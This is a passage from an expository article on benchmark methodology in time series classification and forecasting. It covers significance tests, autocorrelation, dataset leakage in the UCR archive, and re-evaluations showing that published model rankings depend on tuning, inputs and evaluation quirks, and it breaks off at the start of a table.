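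Averages over an archive use far more test cases, but they weight every dataset equally, so a single case counts for more in a small dataset. One more correct answer on AtrialFibrillation raises the average over 30 datasets by 0.22 points, the same as 233 more on PenDigits. *RTSM* (Tenzing, Tegon and colleagues, 2026) introduced a classifier that applies the same attention module repeatedly. It averages 72.81% over the 30 UEA datasets, 1.60 points ahead of the next model, MambaSL. Eight more correct answers in total on the two 15-case test sets would be enough for a lead of that size.

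If the two models disagreed on 20% of the cases in every dataset, the standard error of the average gap would be about 0.85 points, and the two smallest datasets would contribute 41% of the gap's variance. The lead would then be 1.9 standard errors, without accounting for variation between seeds, as the benchmark runs used only one. Choosing configurations by their scores on such small test sets would also add bias, though Tenzing and colleagues avoid this in their main comparison by using separate validation data.

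### What McNemar's test leaves out

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, measured how often five statistical tests detect a difference between algorithms when none exists. For algorithms that researchers can run only once, McNemar's test was the only one with an acceptable rate of false alarms. He advises against ever using the test for a difference between two proportions, because it ignores the fact that both algorithms are evaluated on the same test examples.

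If ten runs are feasible, he recommends five rounds of twofold cross-validation, in which each half of the data serves once for training and once for testing. This also measures how much the results depend on the choice of training data. McNemar's test on one run of each model accounts only for the choice of test cases, so a new pair of seeds could still reverse a significant result.

The formulas also assume independent cases, and many time series datasets record the same few people again and again. Epilepsy, in which healthy volunteers act out seizures and everyday activities, has 138 test cases from three people. If one of them moves in an unusual way, a model may fail on dozens of cases at once. With $m$ cases per person and a correlation of $\rho$ between the results for the same person, the variance grows by a factor of

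$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

For Epilepsy, $m$ is 46. A correlation of just 0.1 gives a factor of 5.5, so the 138 cases are worth about 25 independent ones, and the standard error at 90% accuracy rises from 2.6 to 6.0 points. PenDigits is less extreme, but its thousands of digits come from only 44 writers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for comparisons that are paired and clustered in this way, but they require knowing which person produced each case.

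### Why thousands of forecast windows are few observations

Forecasting test sets look much larger. *TSFLab* (2026), a software workbench for forecasting research, documents that the ETTh1 file has 17,420 hours and that the usual protocol uses the first 14,400. The protocol assigns 12 months to training, 4 to validation and 4 to testing, which is 8,640, 2,880 and 2,880 hours at 30 days to a month. Some papers, such as *Decomposing the Time Series Forecasting Pipeline* (2025), print 8,545, 2,881 and 2,881 instead. These match the number of positions for a 96-step lookback window before the code subtracts the horizon, so they appear to be window counts.

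The lookback window of a test forecast may reach into the validation period, but all the values it predicts must lie in the test period, a rule that *MixBench-TS* (2026) spells out. That leaves $2{,}880-H+1$ positions at horizon $H$:

| Horizon | Window positions | Windows without overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 2,785 | 30 |
| 192 | 2,689 | 15 |
| 336 | 2,545 | 8 |
| 720 | 2,161 | 4 |

At horizon 720, neighboring windows share 719 of their 720 target hours. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) shows that if the underlying values are independent, averages over windows of length $W$ that start $h$ steps apart have a correlation of exactly $(W-h)/W$. For neighboring 720-hour windows, this is 0.9986, so moving the window by one hour adds almost no new information. The Exchange dataset is smaller still. Its test period is 1,517 days, according to *Channel-aware Contrastive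 Conditional Diffusion for Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2024), which is enough for two separate 720-day windows.

Four is only an approximate count of the independent observations on ETTh1, however. Four windows would contain 2,880 useful comparisons if the models' errors in different hours were independent, but usually they are not. Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeking SOTA* that strong autocorrelation and regular cycles dominate the standard forecasting datasets. A model that gets the shape of the daily cycle slightly wrong can repeat the mistake every day.

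The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average. If $\rho_j$ is the correlation between values $j$ steps apart, it is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+2\sum_{j\ge1}\rho_j}$$

If each test hour gives one difference between the two models' squared errors, 2,880 hours can contain far fewer than 2,880 independent differences. When the differences in neighboring hours have a correlation of 0.95, and the correlation falls geometrically with distance, the 2,880 hours are equivalent to about 74 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.99, they are equivalent to about 14.

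Some dependence can't be measured within the test period. The ETT records begin on July 1, 2016, so the ETTh1 test period runs from late October 2017 to late February 2018 and covers a single winter. *TSFLab* gives an average oil temperature of 17.13 in the training period and 4.85 in the test period. A model that copes well with this shift gains an advantage in every window, but the data can't show whether it would do so again the next winter. The seven channels don't help, since they all come from the same transformer over the same months.

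### The Diebold-Mariano test

Economists have compared forecasts on short, autocorrelated records for decades. The standard test comes from Diebold and Mariano (1994), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*. It uses the loss difference $d_t$, which is one model's error minus the other's for the same forecast. In a benchmark, this could be the difference in MSE for one window. With $P$ forecasts and an average difference of $\bar d$, the statistic is

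$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2/P}},\qquad \hat\sigma^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j\ge1}w_j\hat\gamma_j$$

Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, and $\hat\gamma_j$ is the covariance between differences $j$ steps apart. The weights $w_j$ fall to zero beyond a chosen distance, because a finite sample can't estimate distant covariances reliably. The sum makes the test robust to autocorrelation. Without it, the test would count every window as an independent observation.

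The correction can change the conclusion. Suppose the 2,880 hourly differences behind the invented forecasting gap of 0.004 in MSE have a standard deviation of 0.05. If they were independent, the standard error would be 0.0009, and the gap would seem clear at 4.3 standard errors. With the correlation of 0.95, the standard error is 0.0058, and the gap is only 0.7 standard errors.

The test assumes that the differences are stationary, meaning that their average and correlation pattern stay the same throughout the period, and it needs a record that is long compared with the horizon. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, a software package for such tests, simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasts. A test at the 5% level should give a false positive in 5% of these comparisons. With 75 observations and a horizon of 12 steps, the original version gave one in about 16%, and a common variant with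 Newey-West weights in about 12 to 13%. Newer versions that allow for the uncertainty in $\hat\sigma^2$ stayed close to 5%.

Those 75 observations amount to about six horizons. The 2,161 windows on ETTh1 at horizon 720 amount to three, so the original test is probably unsafe there too, despite the large number. A well-known small-sample correction by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold multiplies the statistic by

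$$\sqrt{\frac{P+1-2H+H(H-1)/P}{P}}$$

At horizon 96 on ETTh1, the correction factor is 0.97, which barely changes the statistic. At horizon 720 it is 0.67, which cuts the statistic by a third. In Shin and Schor's simulations, this correction lowered the false alarm rate only to about 10 to 11%.

### Comparing blocks of time

*ForeComp* also includes a simpler approach, which cuts the test period into separate blocks, averages the loss difference in each, and runs an ordinary t-test on the averages. Suppose the newer model beats the older one by 0.010, 0.006 and 0.002 in the first three 30-day blocks of ETTh1 and loses by 0.002 in the fourth. The average advantage is 0.004, with a standard error of 0.0026, so $t$ is about 1.5. With four blocks, $t$ would have to reach 3.18 to be significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.004 to 0.012.

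The block bootstrap avoids a formula for the variance. It draws blocks of consecutive observations at random, with replacement, until it has a record as long as the original, and then computes the average difference. Using blocks preserves the correlation between neighboring observations within each block. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the averages shows the uncertainty. The method assumes that the series is stationary and that the blocks are long enough to contain most of the dependence, but numerous enough to represent the variety of conditions.

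At long horizons, one test period may not provide enough blocks that are also long enough to preserve dependence. Resampling the four invented blocks gives a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.008, half as wide as the t-test interval. The extra precision is misleading, because four blocks are too few to show how unusual a fifth might be. Using shorter blocks would increase their number but break up the dependence that the method is supposed to preserve.

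### Forecasts and models

Diebold cautioned in a 2015 retrospective that he and Mariano designed their test to compare forecasts, not models. The test takes two lists of forecasts as given, regardless of what produced them. As with McNemar's test, a significant result therefore applies only to the two trained networks.

Economists have used the test to compare models anyway. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in a comment on the retrospective, argued that the test would have had much less success if it applied only to judgmental forecasts such as surveys, because such data are scarce. *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy* (Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga, 2026) develops a version that keeps its false-alarm rate correct despite the noise from fitting the models.

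### What an audit of the UCR archive found

Test cases should be independent of the training set as well as of each other. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) checked this for all 128 datasets of the UCR archive in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*. They traced each dataset to its original study, then examined how the archive had turned the data into a labeled task and split the cases. Language-model agents read the sources and drafted the records, which other agents reviewed. When the agents disagreed or had low confidence in a verdict, the researchers decided it. A separate program looked for test series with exactly the same values as a training series.

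| Verdict on the split | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Leakage between training and test set | 41 |
| Too little information to check | 65 |
| Different sources in training and test set | 7 |
| Different periods of the same ongoing process | 7 |
| Artificially generated data, not assessed for this | 8 |

Of the 41 datasets with leakage, 17 contain duplicated series. In the other 24, the training and test sets share people, devices or recordings in a way that doesn't suit the task. For example, all 200 heartbeats in ECG200 come from one recording of one patient. In Wafer, a semiconductor manufacturing dataset, the six sensor traces of each wafer count as separate cases, and 690 wafers have traces in both sets.

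To see how much duplicates matter, Swelam and colleagues ran MiniRocket, a fast classifier that uses convolutional filters, and scored the duplicated test cases separately. They ran the same check on the UEA archive, which has duplicates too. The last column follows from the others:

| Dataset | Duplicated test cases | Accuracy on duplicates | Accuracy on the rest | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
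| PowerCons (UCR) | 67 of 180 (37%) | 100% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Crop (UCR) | 2,753 of 16,800 (16%) | 99.2% | 72.2% | 76.6% |
| Worms (UCR) | 10 of 77 (13%) | 100% | 70.1% | 74.0% |
| PEMS-SF (UEA) | 79 of 173 (46%) | 100% | 68.1% | 82.7% |

PowerCons has the largest share of duplicates in the UCR archive, but they hardly raise its score because the task is easy. On PEMS-SF, overall accuracy is nearly 15 points higher than accuracy on the new cases. Removing the duplicates from the training data lowered MiniRocket's accuracy on several datasets. Duplicates can also lower a score. In ElectricDevices, some identical series have conflicting labels, and MiniRocket gets only 36.5% of the duplicated cases right.

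Duplicates that raise every model's score can either narrow or widen the gap between two models. If both models recall all 79 duplicates in PEMS-SF, only the other 94 cases can separate them, and a two-point gap on those cases shrinks to 1.1 points in the table. If one model memorizes better than the other, the duplicates would give it an advantage. Neither effect can be large in seven of the 17 datasets with duplicates, because only one or two test cases are affected in each.

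According to the audit, the label in 52 of the 128 datasets doesn't correspond to a real prediction problem. The three datasets that its title refers to come from an experiment on detecting internal bleeding in pigs, but the archive's task is to identify which of 52 pigs produced the recording. In ItalyPowerDemand, the task is to tell whether a day's electricity demand comes from the cold or the warm half of the year. Other datasets are simulations or staged recordings made to demonstrate a method. Two classifiers can still be compared on the same task with these labels, but it is harder to say what use a one-point improvement would be.

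Some recordings also appear in the archive as several datasets, one for each channel. The three pig datasets contain different pressure measurements from the same animals, and the gesture recordings in CricketX, CricketY and CricketZ differ only in the direction of movement. A model that suits one of these recordings may win on all three of its datasets, and tests that treat each dataset as an independent observation would count these as three separate wins.

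The counts of duplicates are reliable, since anyone can repeat them on the published files. The judgments about shared sources depend more on incomplete documentation and on what counts as a new case in practice. For example, a heartbeat from a patient already in the training data is a fair test for some applications but useless for others. Swelam and colleagues still consider the archive "a reasonable instrument for comparing algorithms", and nothing in the audit implies that the published rankings are wrong. They object to reading an archive-wide score as a measure of how well a classifier would work on new patients, machines or homes.

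## What re-running published forecasting models showed

A gap can be much larger than the variation between seeds and still come from unequal conditions. A re-evaluation, which reruns published models under a common protocol, can reveal this. Forecasting has had several since 2022. All percentage differences in MSE in this section are relative.

### Linear models against Transformers

Zeng and colleagues suspected that the early Transformer papers had used weak baselines. The Transformers predicted the whole horizon at once, while the baselines predicted one step at a time and used each forecast as input for the next, so their errors built up over hundreds of steps.

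To separate this strategy from the architecture, Zeng and colleagues built a very simple model that also predicts everything at once. It takes a channel's lookback window $x$, of length $L$, and multiplies it by one weight matrix to get $H$ forecasts:

$$\hat y = Wx,\qquad W\in\mathbb{R}^{H\times L}$$

All channels share the matrix, and no channel's forecast uses another channel's past. The DLinear variant first splits the window into a moving average and a remainder, each with its own matrix. The NLinear variant first subtracts the last observed value from the window, then adds it back at the end.

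The table gives MSEs at horizon 96 for the best of the three linear models, for FEDformer, and for a rule that simply repeats the last observed value:

| Dataset | Best linear model | FEDformer | Repeat last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.140 | 0.193 | 1.588 |
| Exchange | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.081 |
| Traffic | 0.410 | 0.587 | 2.723 |
| Weather | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

The linear models beat FEDformer by 19 to 45%, far more than scores usually vary between random seeds. On Exchange, even repeating the last value beats FEDformer by 45%. The linear models had a longer lookback window, but most of the Transformers did not improve when Zeng and colleagues gave them longer windows too.

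More linear forecasters followed, and their papers ranked them against each other. Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, proved that several of them are the same model written differently. A moving average is itself a multiplication by a fixed matrix $D$, so DLinear's trend is $Dx$ and its remainder is $x-Dx$. With matrix $B$ for the remainder and $C$ for the trend, the forecast is

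$$B(x-Dx)+CDx=(B-BD+CD)\,x$$

plus a constant. This is again one matrix times $x$. Conversely, setting $B=C=A$ produces any matrix $A$, so DLinear can represent exactly the same functions as the plain linear model. The same is true of FITS, which works on the frequencies in a series, if it keeps all frequencies and $L\ge H-2$. NLinear is slightly more restricted, because each row of its matrix must sum to 1.

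The training error of a linear model has a single minimum, so linear models that represent the same functions should end up with nearly the same forecasts. Toner and Darlow confirmed this. They also computed the least-squares solution directly, which requires no seed, learning rate or stopping rule. It forecast better than the trained versions in 72% of the test settings.

A gap between DLinear and the plain linear model therefore can't come from what either one can represent. Yet Zeng and colleagues report an MSE of 0.643 for DLinear and 0.964 for the plain model on Exchange at horizon 720. The cause must be the training, such as the starting weights, the learning rate or the stopping point. If training alone can produce a gap of 33% between equivalent models, a gap of 1% between two linear variants is very little evidence about their design.

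### Five winners, run again together

Newer models soon overtook the linear models. PatchTST (2023) cuts each channel into short segments and applies attention to them. TimeMixer, iTransformer and TimeXer followed in 2024. iTransformer applies attention across channels instead of time steps, and TimeXer applies it across both segments and channels. Most of these papers reported that the new model won the majority of comparisons.

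Those reports could all be correct, because each paper compared its model mainly with older ones. But if every new model really was better than the last, the newest should perform best when all of them run under the same conditions. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison in *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, the study whose ETTh2 results showed the effect of reporting the best seed.

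The first version covers five models and 14 datasets from energy, economics, transport, health and the environment. Each hyperparameter search had 40 trials, which varied the lookback window, learning rate, number of layers and model size. Brigato and colleagues chose the configuration with the lowest validation error and trained it with three seeds. In total, they trained more than 3,500 networks.

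| Model | Wins in its own paper | First places in the re-evaluation | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 50.0% | 3 of 14 | 3.21 |
| PatchTST | 87.5% | 3 of 14 | 2.93 |
| TimeMixer | 93.8% with shared settings, 81.2% with tuning | 3 of 14 | 3.00 |
| iTransformer | 33.3% | 2 of 14 | 2.93 |
| TimeXer | 85.7% | 3 of 14 | 2.93 |

The second column counts wins separately for each dataset and horizon, while the last two columns use the mean MSE over seeds and horizons. Five equally good models would each have an average rank of 3, so these results are very close to a five-way tie.

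The first places come from the printed scores, with two adjustments. The main results table repeats TimeMixer's ETTm2 numbers for Electricity, apparently a copying error, but the appendix gives 0.156, the best of the five. On BenzeneConcentration, an air pollution dataset, DLinear and TimeMixer tie to four decimals, but the average ranks imply that TimeMixer was slightly ahead.

Many of the individual wins are also narrow. On six of the 14 datasets, not counting the tie on BenzeneConcentration, the winner leads the runner-up by less than 1%. On Weather, for example, TimeXer has an MSE of 0.2237 and PatchTST has 0.2245.

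Brigato and colleagues also built a sixth model, iPatch, from parts of iTransformer and PatchTST. It had the best average rank of the six and the second-lowest average MSE, a result many papers would have presented as a new state of the art. A significance test detected no overall difference among the six models.

The journal version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026), expands the comparison to eight models and the hyperparameter searches to about 5,000 networks. It keeps the 14 datasets and the main conclusion that slight changes in the setup can change which model looks best. The scores, ranks and examples here are from the first version.

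### How datasets and horizons decide the winner

iTransformer has the lowest average MSE over all 14 datasets, at 0.57. TimeXer comes next with 0.71, a gap of 20%. Nearly all of that gap comes from MotorImagery, a set of brain recordings on which iTransformer has an MSE of 1.69 and TimeXer has 3.65. Without this dataset, the averages are 0.483 and 0.486, and iTransformer's lead shrinks to 0.6%.

MotorImagery has this much influence on the average because its errors are several times larger than those on the other datasets. Halving an MSE of 3.65 lowers a 14-dataset average by 0.13, while halving TimeXer's 0.17 on Electricity lowers it by only 0.006. Comparing relative gaps or ranks on each dataset avoids this problem, though ranks don't show that iTransformer's advantage on MotorImagery is very large.

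Dropping a single horizon can have a similar effect. Brigato and colleagues averaged the MSE over the four ETT datasets, Weather and Exchange, leaving out one horizon at a time. They excluded TimeMixer, which had failed to converge on Exchange:

| Horizon left out | DLinear | PatchTST | TimeXer | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.486 | 0.438 | **0.435** | 0.437 |
| 192 | 0.462 | 0.420 | **0.417** | 0.418 |
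| 336 | **0.335** | 0.357 | 0.360 | 0.371 |
| 720 | 0.406 | 0.322 | 0.323 | **0.318** |

Three different models win, depending on which horizon is missing. TimeXer and iTransformer lead by only 0.2 to 1.2%, so it is not surprising that the winner changes. DLinear leads by 6% when horizon 336 is left out, because that removes its worst result. The four averages imply that its MSE was about 0.68 at horizon 336 but only 0.47 at horizon 720, whereas the other three models did worst at 720, as expected, so something probably went wrong for DLinear at 336.

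Researchers can also change a model's share of wins by grouping the results differently. In its own paper, iTransformer wins 33.3% of the comparisons when each combination of dataset and horizon counts separately. Averaging over the horizons and treating the four ETT datasets as one raises this to 71.4%. The grouping is defensible because the ETT datasets are so similar, but the two figures give very different impressions of the same forecasts.

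Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how far a choice of datasets could go. They ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets. Seven methods were classical, such as exponential smoothing, and six were neural networks. Then they searched for the subset of datasets that made each method look best:

| Datasets chosen | Methods that can rank first | Methods that can rank in the top three |
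|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |

Depending on which four datasets were chosen, six of the 13 methods could come first. Informer could rank first on up to five chosen datasets, even though its rank on single datasets ranged from 1 to 13. Over the full collection, the neural network NHITS and the exponential smoothing method ETS had the best median ranks, and ETS's rank varied less.

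These percentages describe a worst case, in which a determined researcher searches for favorable datasets. There are 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13, and a method counts if it ranks first in even one of those selections. The percentages don't measure how often researchers actually search this way.

An honest researcher with few datasets can still name the wrong winner by chance. Roque and colleagues found that testing on six datasets instead of three lowered this risk by about 40%. More than half of the risk remains, and six datasets is at the upper end of what the papers they reviewed typically used. The benefit would probably be smaller if the six datasets were as closely related as the four ETT sets.

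Testing on many datasets doesn't help if the comparison omits the strongest method. Qiu and colleagues added two older methods that the PatchTST, FEDformer and Crossformer papers had left out. On NASDAQ stock data, vector autoregression, a classical linear method that uses all channels, has an error of 0.462, compared with 0.567 for PatchTST. On wind power data, linear regression has an error of 0.583, slightly below Crossformer's 0.590. But on ILI, a dataset of influenza-like illness, linear regression does far worse than PatchTST, with an error of 4.856 compared with 0.835.

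### Tuning, lookback windows and copied scores

A baseline is an existing model that a paper uses for comparison. Its score can depend heavily on how much the researchers tune it. Brigato and colleagues ran DLinear on Weather at horizon 96 with standard settings and got an MSE of 0.198. Tuning lowered the MSE by 15%, to 0.168. A new model with an MSE of 0.180 would have 9% lower error than DLinear with standard settings, but 7% higher error than the tuned version.

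Earlier papers contain a similar split. Some report 0.176 for DLinear on this task after tuning, and others report 0.195 or 0.196 with uniform settings. The uniform settings began as an attempt to compare models fairly by giving each one a lookback window of 96 steps. Linear models underfit on such short windows, so this put DLinear at a known disadvantage.

*Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues, 2025) tuned the lookback window separately for each model. It tried five lengths from 96 to 720 steps, with 20 trials for each combination of model, dataset and horizon, and averaged the results over five seeds. Models that forecast each channel from its own past did best with a window of 96 in only 11% of cases, while models that also use the other channels did best with 96 or 192 in 55% of cases.

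A fixed window of 96 steps therefore tends to favor models that combine channels. It can also reverse the ranking of two such models. On Weather at horizon 96, Crossformer, a Transformer that applies attention across both time and channels, beats TimeMixer when both use 96 input steps but loses to it when both use 336.

Some papers tune the window only for their own model. Abdelmalak and colleagues cite one that tries several windows for its new method but keeps the baselines' window at 96. Copying baseline scores from earlier papers makes such differences harder to notice, because the conditions behind each score may be described only in its original paper.

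The two re-evaluations show how risky it is to combine scores from different sources. Both report an average MSE over the four horizons on ETTm2:

| Model | Brigato and colleagues | Abdelmalak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.151 | 0.289 |
| PatchTST | 0.156 | 0.258 |
| iTransformer | 0.166 | 0.257 |

The scores in the first column are 35 to 48% lower. All three models shift in the same direction, so the most likely cause is a difference in how the researchers prepared or scored the data. DLinear is the best of the three in one study and the worst in the other. If a paper tested its own model under the second protocol but copied baseline scores from the first, even an excellent model would look poor. With the reverse combination, a poor model would appear to beat the baselines by a wide margin.

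### Design choices outside the headline architecture

Even careful tuning does not make two models comparable in every respect. In *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026) changed one design choice at a time in several well-known models. They used the Electricity, Weather, Traffic and Solar datasets, a horizon of 96 and three seeds.

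One of these choices is whether the channels share all their parameters. A global model uses the same parameters for every channel, while a hybrid model adds a few that belong to a single channel. On Electricity, this lets the network learn something specific about each customer. Papers often don't mention the choice, and readers may have to look for it in the code. Crossformer and TimeMixer have channel-specific parameters, while iTransformer does not. Moretti and colleagues tested each model both ways:

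| Dataset | Model | MSE, global | MSE, hybrid | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | iTransformer | 0.154 | 0.139 | −10% |
| Electricity | Crossformer | 0.146 | 0.141 | −3% |
| Electricity | TimeMixer | 0.180 | 0.151 | −16% |
| Traffic | iTransformer | 0.409 | 0.435 | +6% |
| Traffic | Crossformer | 0.512 | 0.540 | +5% |
| Traffic | TimeMixer | 0.463 | 0.464 | +0.2% |

For iTransformer on Electricity, the seed standard deviation rounds to 0.000 in both versions, so the drop of 0.015 is more than 30 standard errors, too large to attribute to a lucky seed. But the drop is unrelated to attention across channels, iTransformer's distinguishing feature.

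Whether models have channel-specific parameters can also determine which one wins. In their original forms on Electricity, Crossformer has an MSE of 0.141 and iTransformer has 0.154, so Crossformer leads by 8%. When both have channel-specific parameters, iTransformer leads by 1.4%.

On Traffic, the extra parameters make iTransformer and Crossformer worse. Moretti and colleagues note that the effect may depend on whether the channels measure similar things. All the Traffic channels measure road occupancy, so there may be little for the extra parameters to learn except noise. That can't be the full explanation, because the Electricity channels also all measure one quantity, and the extra parameters help there.

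Another hidden difference is whether a model receives calendar information, such as the hour of the day. iTransformer does in its original code, but PatchTST, DLinear and Crossformer do not. The results on Solar, which records the output of 137 solar power plants, show how much this can matter:

| Calendar inputs | PatchTST, MSE | iTransformer, MSE |
|---|---|---|
| With | 0.196 ± 0.001 | 0.197 ± 0.002 |
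| Without | 0.225 ± 0.003 | 0.221 ± 0.003 |

If each model were run as published, PatchTST's error would be 0.225 and iTransformer's 0.197, so iTransformer would appear 12% better. With equal inputs, PatchTST is 0.5% better when both models receive calendar information and 1.8% worse when neither does. Both of these gaps are less than two standard errors.

Moretti and colleagues then gave standard networks the same inputs and careful tuning. A plain multilayer perceptron (MLP) matched TimeMixer's MSE of 0.129 on Electricity and came within 1% of it on Weather and Traffic. The best model on Weather was a separate linear regression for each channel, with an MSE of 0.144. PatchTST still had the lowest error on Electricity and Traffic, beating the next best model by 3% and 5%, and its scores hardly varied with the seed. The experiment shows that simple models are often competitive, but some differences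 between architectures remained.

A further test replaced iTransformer's attention across channels with an ordinary feedforward layer. The MSE stayed about the same on Electricity, Weather and Traffic, and improved by 7% on Solar, from 0.208 to 0.194. iTransformer's good results on these datasets therefore don't show that attention across channels is useful there.

*TimeRecipe* takes a similar approach on a larger scale, with more than 10,000 experiments on components such as normalization and the separation of trends from seasonal patterns. Better training can also make simple networks more competitive. In *ReNF*, an MLP outperformed recent complex models on nearly all benchmarks, helped by a method that smooths its parameters during training. Attributing this lead to the architecture would require knowing how the other models perform with the same smoothing.

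### The discarded last batch

The test program that drops an incomplete last batch, described earlier, can change the ranking as well as the scores. Qiu and colleagues tested three models on ETTh2 with a horizon of 336 steps and different batch sizes. There are 2,545 test windows, so the number discarded is the remainder after dividing by the batch size:

| Batch size | Windows discarded | PatchTST, MSE | FEDformer, MSE | DLinear, MSE |
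|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4203 | **0.4120** | 0.4874 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.4138 | **0.4084** | 0.4831 |
| 64 | 49 | **0.3999** | 0.4022 | 0.4726 |
| 128 | 113 | **0.3750** | 0.3921 | 0.4539 |
| 512 | 497 | **0.3483** | 0.3736 | 0.4251 |

With every window included, FEDformer leads PatchTST by 2.0%. At a batch size of 64, PatchTST leads by 0.6%, and at 128 by 4.4%.

Discarding the last 113 windows removes only 4% of the test set, but these windows are unusually hard. The averages imply that PatchTST's MSE on them is about 1.4, nearly four times its error on the rest, while FEDformer's is about 0.84. Discarding them therefore hides a stretch in which PatchTST does much worse than FEDformer.

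The problem is easy to fix by scoring every window, as Abdelmalak and colleagues did in their re-evaluation. For older results, readers need to know whether the code dropped the last batch and what batch size it used. The effect probably also varies between datasets, since it depends on how unusual the end of the test period is.

### Objections to the re-evaluations

Defenders of a particular model can argue that the re-evaluations did not tune it well enough, and there is some evidence for this. TimeMixer's average MSE over the ETT datasets is 0.333 in its original paper but 0.349 in the study by Brigato and colleagues. They restricted the model's size because of its high memory use, although they think this made little difference. Other models improved, such as iTransformer, whose average MSE on the same datasets fell from 0.383 in its original paper to 0.344.

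In the study by Abdelmalak and colleagues, PatchTST had the best average rank among ten model variants, at 2.14 against 2.71 for the next best. But iTransformer's MSE on Electricity was 0.220, 24% higher than the 0.178 in its original paper. Twenty tuning trials were probably too few for iTransformer, so part of PatchTST's lead may come from poor tuning of the other models.

Brigato and colleagues reply that suboptimal tuning supports their argument, because it shows how easily small changes in setup alter the ranking. This is a good argument against the claim that one model always wins, but it doesn't show that the models would be equally good at their best. Their check on the search itself is somewhat more reassuring, since a second, independent search at horizon 96 led to similar scores for most of the models and datasets they tried.

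Another objection is that the models may look alike because the benchmarks are too easy. Abdelmalak and colleagues tested this with six simulated systems, such as a double pendulum, in which the channels strongly influence each other. DLinear came last on five of the six, and its errors were 45 to 118% higher than Crossformer's. On the double pendulum, its MSE was 0.805, compared with 0.541 for Crossformer and 0.529 for TimeMixer. On the simulated systems, versions of the models that combine channels beat versions that treat them separately in 18 of 24 comparisons, but lost 21 of 28 on the standard datasets.

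Architecture clearly matters on these systems, so a near-tie on ETT or Weather doesn't mean two models will perform alike on other data. Simulated physics differs from most data that forecasters work with, but MotorImagery consists of real recordings and also separates the models clearly. Brigato and colleagues recommend looking for more datasets like it. A small gap on a benchmark where nearly all models score alike is weak evidence that one model is better, and also weak evidence that the two are equally good.

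Some researchers may also see no need to isolate components. Moretti and colleagues discuss the view that fair contests between complete models are enough to drive progress, as they were in image recognition and in the M competitions, a long-running series of forecasting contests. Someone who only wants the best available forecast doesn't need to know why the winning model won. But a paper that credits the win to a new attention mechanism makes a causal claim, and testing that claim requires keeping the rest of the model the same.

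Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto doubt that average error is the right target, a more basic problem that better tuning and fairer inputs would not solve. If a test window contains a few isolated outliers, a model that smooths them out gets a worse MSE than one that follows them, even if the smooth forecast describes the underlying trend better. An energy planner may care more about that trend than about matching every spike. They propose also judging forecasts by whether they preserve trends and seasonal patterns and by how useful they are for decisions. They also recommend examining errors in individual windows to see when a model fails.

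These criteria could separate models that tie on MSE, or show that a model with a slightly worse MSE is the better choice for a given purpose. They would also give researchers more ways to declare a winner. Even the two standard error measures, MSE and MAE, can produce quite different win rates. In the papers that introduced these models, PatchTST wins 87.5% of comparisons by MSE but 59.4% by MAE, and TimeXer wins 85.7% by MSE but 60.7% by MAE. A researcher who adds more measures would therefore need to choose the main one before seeing the results.

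## What re-running published classifiers showed

Classification researchers ran large re-evaluations years before forecasters did. Recent re-evaluations also let us measure the effect of test-set selection, because the same models have now been tested on a benchmark with and without it. Accuracy gaps in this section are in percentage points.

### The 2016 bake-off

In *The Great Time Series Classification Bake Off*, Bagnall, Bostrom and colleagues (2016) rewrote 18 recently published algorithms in a common Java framework and compared them with two standard baselines. One was a nearest-neighbour classifier with dynamic time warping (DTW), a distance measure that stretches and squeezes two series to line them up before comparing them. The other was rotation forest, a general-purpose ensemble of decision trees. The team ran all 20 methods on 100 different splits of each of the 85 datasets then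 in the UCR archive.

Bagnall and colleagues report in their abstract that only nine of the 18 algorithms were significantly more accurate than both baselines (eight in the introduction). The clear winner was COTE, an ensemble their group had proposed. They call their findings "surprising, and a little embarrassing". Poor reimplementation could explain some of the disappointing results, and they say they had varying success in reproducing published scores. For several of the distance-based methods, though, their scores did not differ significantly from the published ones.

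They also found that some baselines had been too easy to beat. Most papers cited an error rate of 17.9% for DTW on Coffee, a dataset of food spectra, and most new algorithms did better. That figure came from unnormalized data. On normalized data, DTW makes no errors on Coffee.

In a successor study, *Bake off redux*, Middlehurst and colleagues added 30 new datasets to make the field less dependent on the UCR archive. The more often researchers test on the same problems, the more likely they are to find improvements that work only on those problems.

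### What a single split hides

The 100 splits were the main difference from earlier practice. To resample a dataset, researchers pool its training and test cases, draw a new random split, and train and score every model again. The spread of the scores then includes variation due to which cases land in the training set and which in the test set. On a fixed split, a deterministic algorithm gets the same score every time, so repeated runs can't show this variation.

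Rounding the data changed the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour classifier described earlier, but it made no significant difference on any dataset once Bagnall and colleagues resampled.

Published results for HIVE-COTE 2.0, a successor to COTE, show how far accuracy on a fixed split can be from the average across splits. *MambaSL* (Jung and Kim, 2026) lists its accuracy on the official splits and a second set of published figures. The second set must be averages over several splits, since 49.8% of 50 test cases, for example, would be 24.9 cases.

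| Dataset | Test cases | Official split | Average over splits |
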